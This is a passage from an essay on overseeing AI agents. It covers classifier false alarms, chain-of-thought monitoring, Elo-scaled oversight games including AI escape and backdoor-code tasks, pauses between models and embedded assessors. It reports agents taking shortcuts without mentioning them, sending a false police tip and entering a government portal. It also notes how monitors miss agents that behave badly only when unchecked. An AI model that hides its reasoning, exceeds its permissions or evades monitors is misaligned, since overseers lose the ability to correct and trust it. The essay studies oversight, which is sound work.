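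In Anthropic's tests, a similar classifier in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. An 83% chance of stopping a bad action is far better than the 7% chance that a person checking a sample would notice it afterwards. But if one action in 10,000 is bad, the classifier raises about 40 false alarms per 10,000 actions and catches the bad one 83% of the time, which makes about 48 false alarms for each true one. A person who reviews these alarms could easily get used to dismissing them.

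Model reviewers may also share the blind spots of the models they check, as KataGo's search shared those of its own network. This risk is obvious when Claude reviews Claude. A different company's model might make different mistakes, though models trained on similar data could still give the same wrong answer. Anthropic says that its new tooling blocked all the cases in the October report when tested on them. That is encouraging, but KataGo also learned to handle the attacks in its training and then lost to variations on them.

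### Reading what a model writes while it thinks

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Reading it can save a reviewer a lot of time, but only if the model writes down what it is doing. For example, a reviewer can read "I'll skip this test because it keeps failing" in seconds, but might need half an hour to work that out from the code.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

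A reviewer who relied entirely on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine without the penalty, and more than one in three with it. With the penalty, the reviewer would also have seen far fewer admissions and might have concluded that the problem was nearly gone. For this reason, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Even without the penalty, the model left some shortcuts out of its reasoning, so someone still has to compare a sample of the reasoning with what the model did.

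### Oversight as a contest between rated players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measure oversight with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. One language model, the Guard, tries to detect or prevent something that another model, the Houdini, tries to get away with. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The difference between the Guard's rating in its role and its opponent's rating as a Houdini gives the Guard's chance of winning.

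Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off when it plays perfectly.

They used four games and estimated how often the overseer would succeed if the other side's general rating were 400 points higher:

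| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out a secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would succeed in debate 50% of the time, while a random overseer would almost never win the other games. So although debate looks by far the safest, the results don't show that it is five times as good a method of oversight.

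Ability also affects each side differently from game to game. In Debate and Wargames, more able models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because more able models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less able models.

Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and adding stages helps only if the task already favours the overseer. In two invented cases, ability helps both sides equally and the final model is 400 points above the first overseer. If neither role is easier, one stage succeeds 9% of the time, and two stages of 200 points succeed 24% × 24%, or about 6%. If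 the game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage between equally able models, one stage succeeds 36% of the time and two succeed 64% × 64%, or about 41%. A third stage lowers the total to about 38%.

This suggests that people who design oversight should look for tasks in which checking is easier than deceiving, rather than rely on a cleverer overseer. Checking a proof in Lean is close to ideal.

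The percentages are much less useful. The models were following instructions to play roles, the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and an AI that describes an escape in a simulation may be unable to carry one out. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The calculation doesn't account for time limits either. A human overseer with six seconds per decision would have a lower rating than the same person with ten minutes, so the gap between the overseer and a fast agent depends on the speed of the work as well as on ability.

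### Waiting periods

Another option is to let agents work at full speed but have them stop at set points. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He then proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this wait as a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

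Such a pause concentrates human review in a single period, so reviewers don't have to keep up with the agents action by action and can run tests that take weeks. As Amdahl's law implies, the pause adds proportionally more to the schedule as the agents get faster. If building a new model takes six months and nothing else can happen during the wait, a 75-day pause adds about 40% to the schedule. If agents shorten the building time to two months, the same pause more than doubles the schedule.

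Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and at least six months to find the January incident. At that pace, a wait of 90 days would be long enough to find the first problem but not the second, and a wait of 60 days would be too short for either. The comparison is rather unfair to the proposal, since testers who spent the whole wait looking for problems would probably find them sooner. But a waiting period is useful only if somebody does that work, and some faults may not appear until a model is much more widely used.

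In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the whole approach is too quick. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and also an international agreement, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build AI first, and would delay large benefits.

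They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Pauses of a few months between models could provide much of the time needed if another year or two of careful work would be enough, but several short pauses won't help much if the work takes decades. The delays in finding these incidents are evidence about how well companies monitor their agents now, but they can't settle how hard the safety work will be.

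### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can help with late disclosure because they don't depend on the company to tell them what happened. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

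Outside assessors may also speed up detection. Anthropic found the missing transcripts from January while preparing material to share with METR. METR hadn't found the incident itself, but preparing for its assessors made Anthropic look at its records again. This is a single case, and Anthropic might have found the transcripts later anyway.

Six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they can ask how the company chose what to search, test whether its monitoring catches problems they have planted, and object if it keeps an incident quiet. How much the public learns from them depends on how much is redacted. Redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's earlier report on Anthropic.

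### Where oversight differs from a game

Chess ratings measure average results, and a loss counts as one point however badly the player lost. A player who wins 9,999 games out of 10,000 has a lead of about 1,600 Elo points and would be the best in the world by far. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour and causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions has the same success rate, but it would cause a disaster about every 17 hours. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

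Engels and colleagues make a related calculation for a repeated risk. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, and a single failure, unlike a lost chess game, means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per round, that chance falls to one half after 69 rounds, or about 16 months at one round a week.

These differences make oversight harder than a game, but others make it easier. Unlike a chess player, who has to beat the opponent under fixed rules, an overseer can change the rules or stop playing. After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This required only the authority to do it, not speed or skill at judging individual actions. As a result, its models could no longer do evaluations that needed the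 live internet.

Limiting an agent's access is a little like making a chess engine play without one of its pieces. Leela beat most strong players at blitz even without its queen, which is a reason for caution. The comparison applies more to restrictions that make an action harder than to those that remove a whole kind of action, since a model that really has no connection can't send a false tip, however capable it is.

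A reviewer may also know things about human aims that the agent doesn't act on. You don't need to be a better programmer than Claude to see that nobody should send the police an invented tip about a real murder. The experiments on human-AI teams, in which people often made things worse by overruling a better AI, were mostly about which answer was correct. Someone who is worse at finding the correct answer can still be the right person to decide what an agent is allowed to do. Knowing human aims helps less with technical decisions, such as whether a test of a new model has missed something, because the reviewer must first understand the work.

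Chess players also see all of their opponent's moves, while the reviewer in the opening example sees a tenth of the agent's. In many cases the agent isn't an opponent. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content when it wrote the tip. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was trying to find out how much the government spent on medicines for skin conditions, according to OpenAI's statement in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. Random samples are fairly good at finding careless behaviour that happens often, but they would be much less reliable against an agent that could tell when someone was checking and behaved badly only when nobody was.
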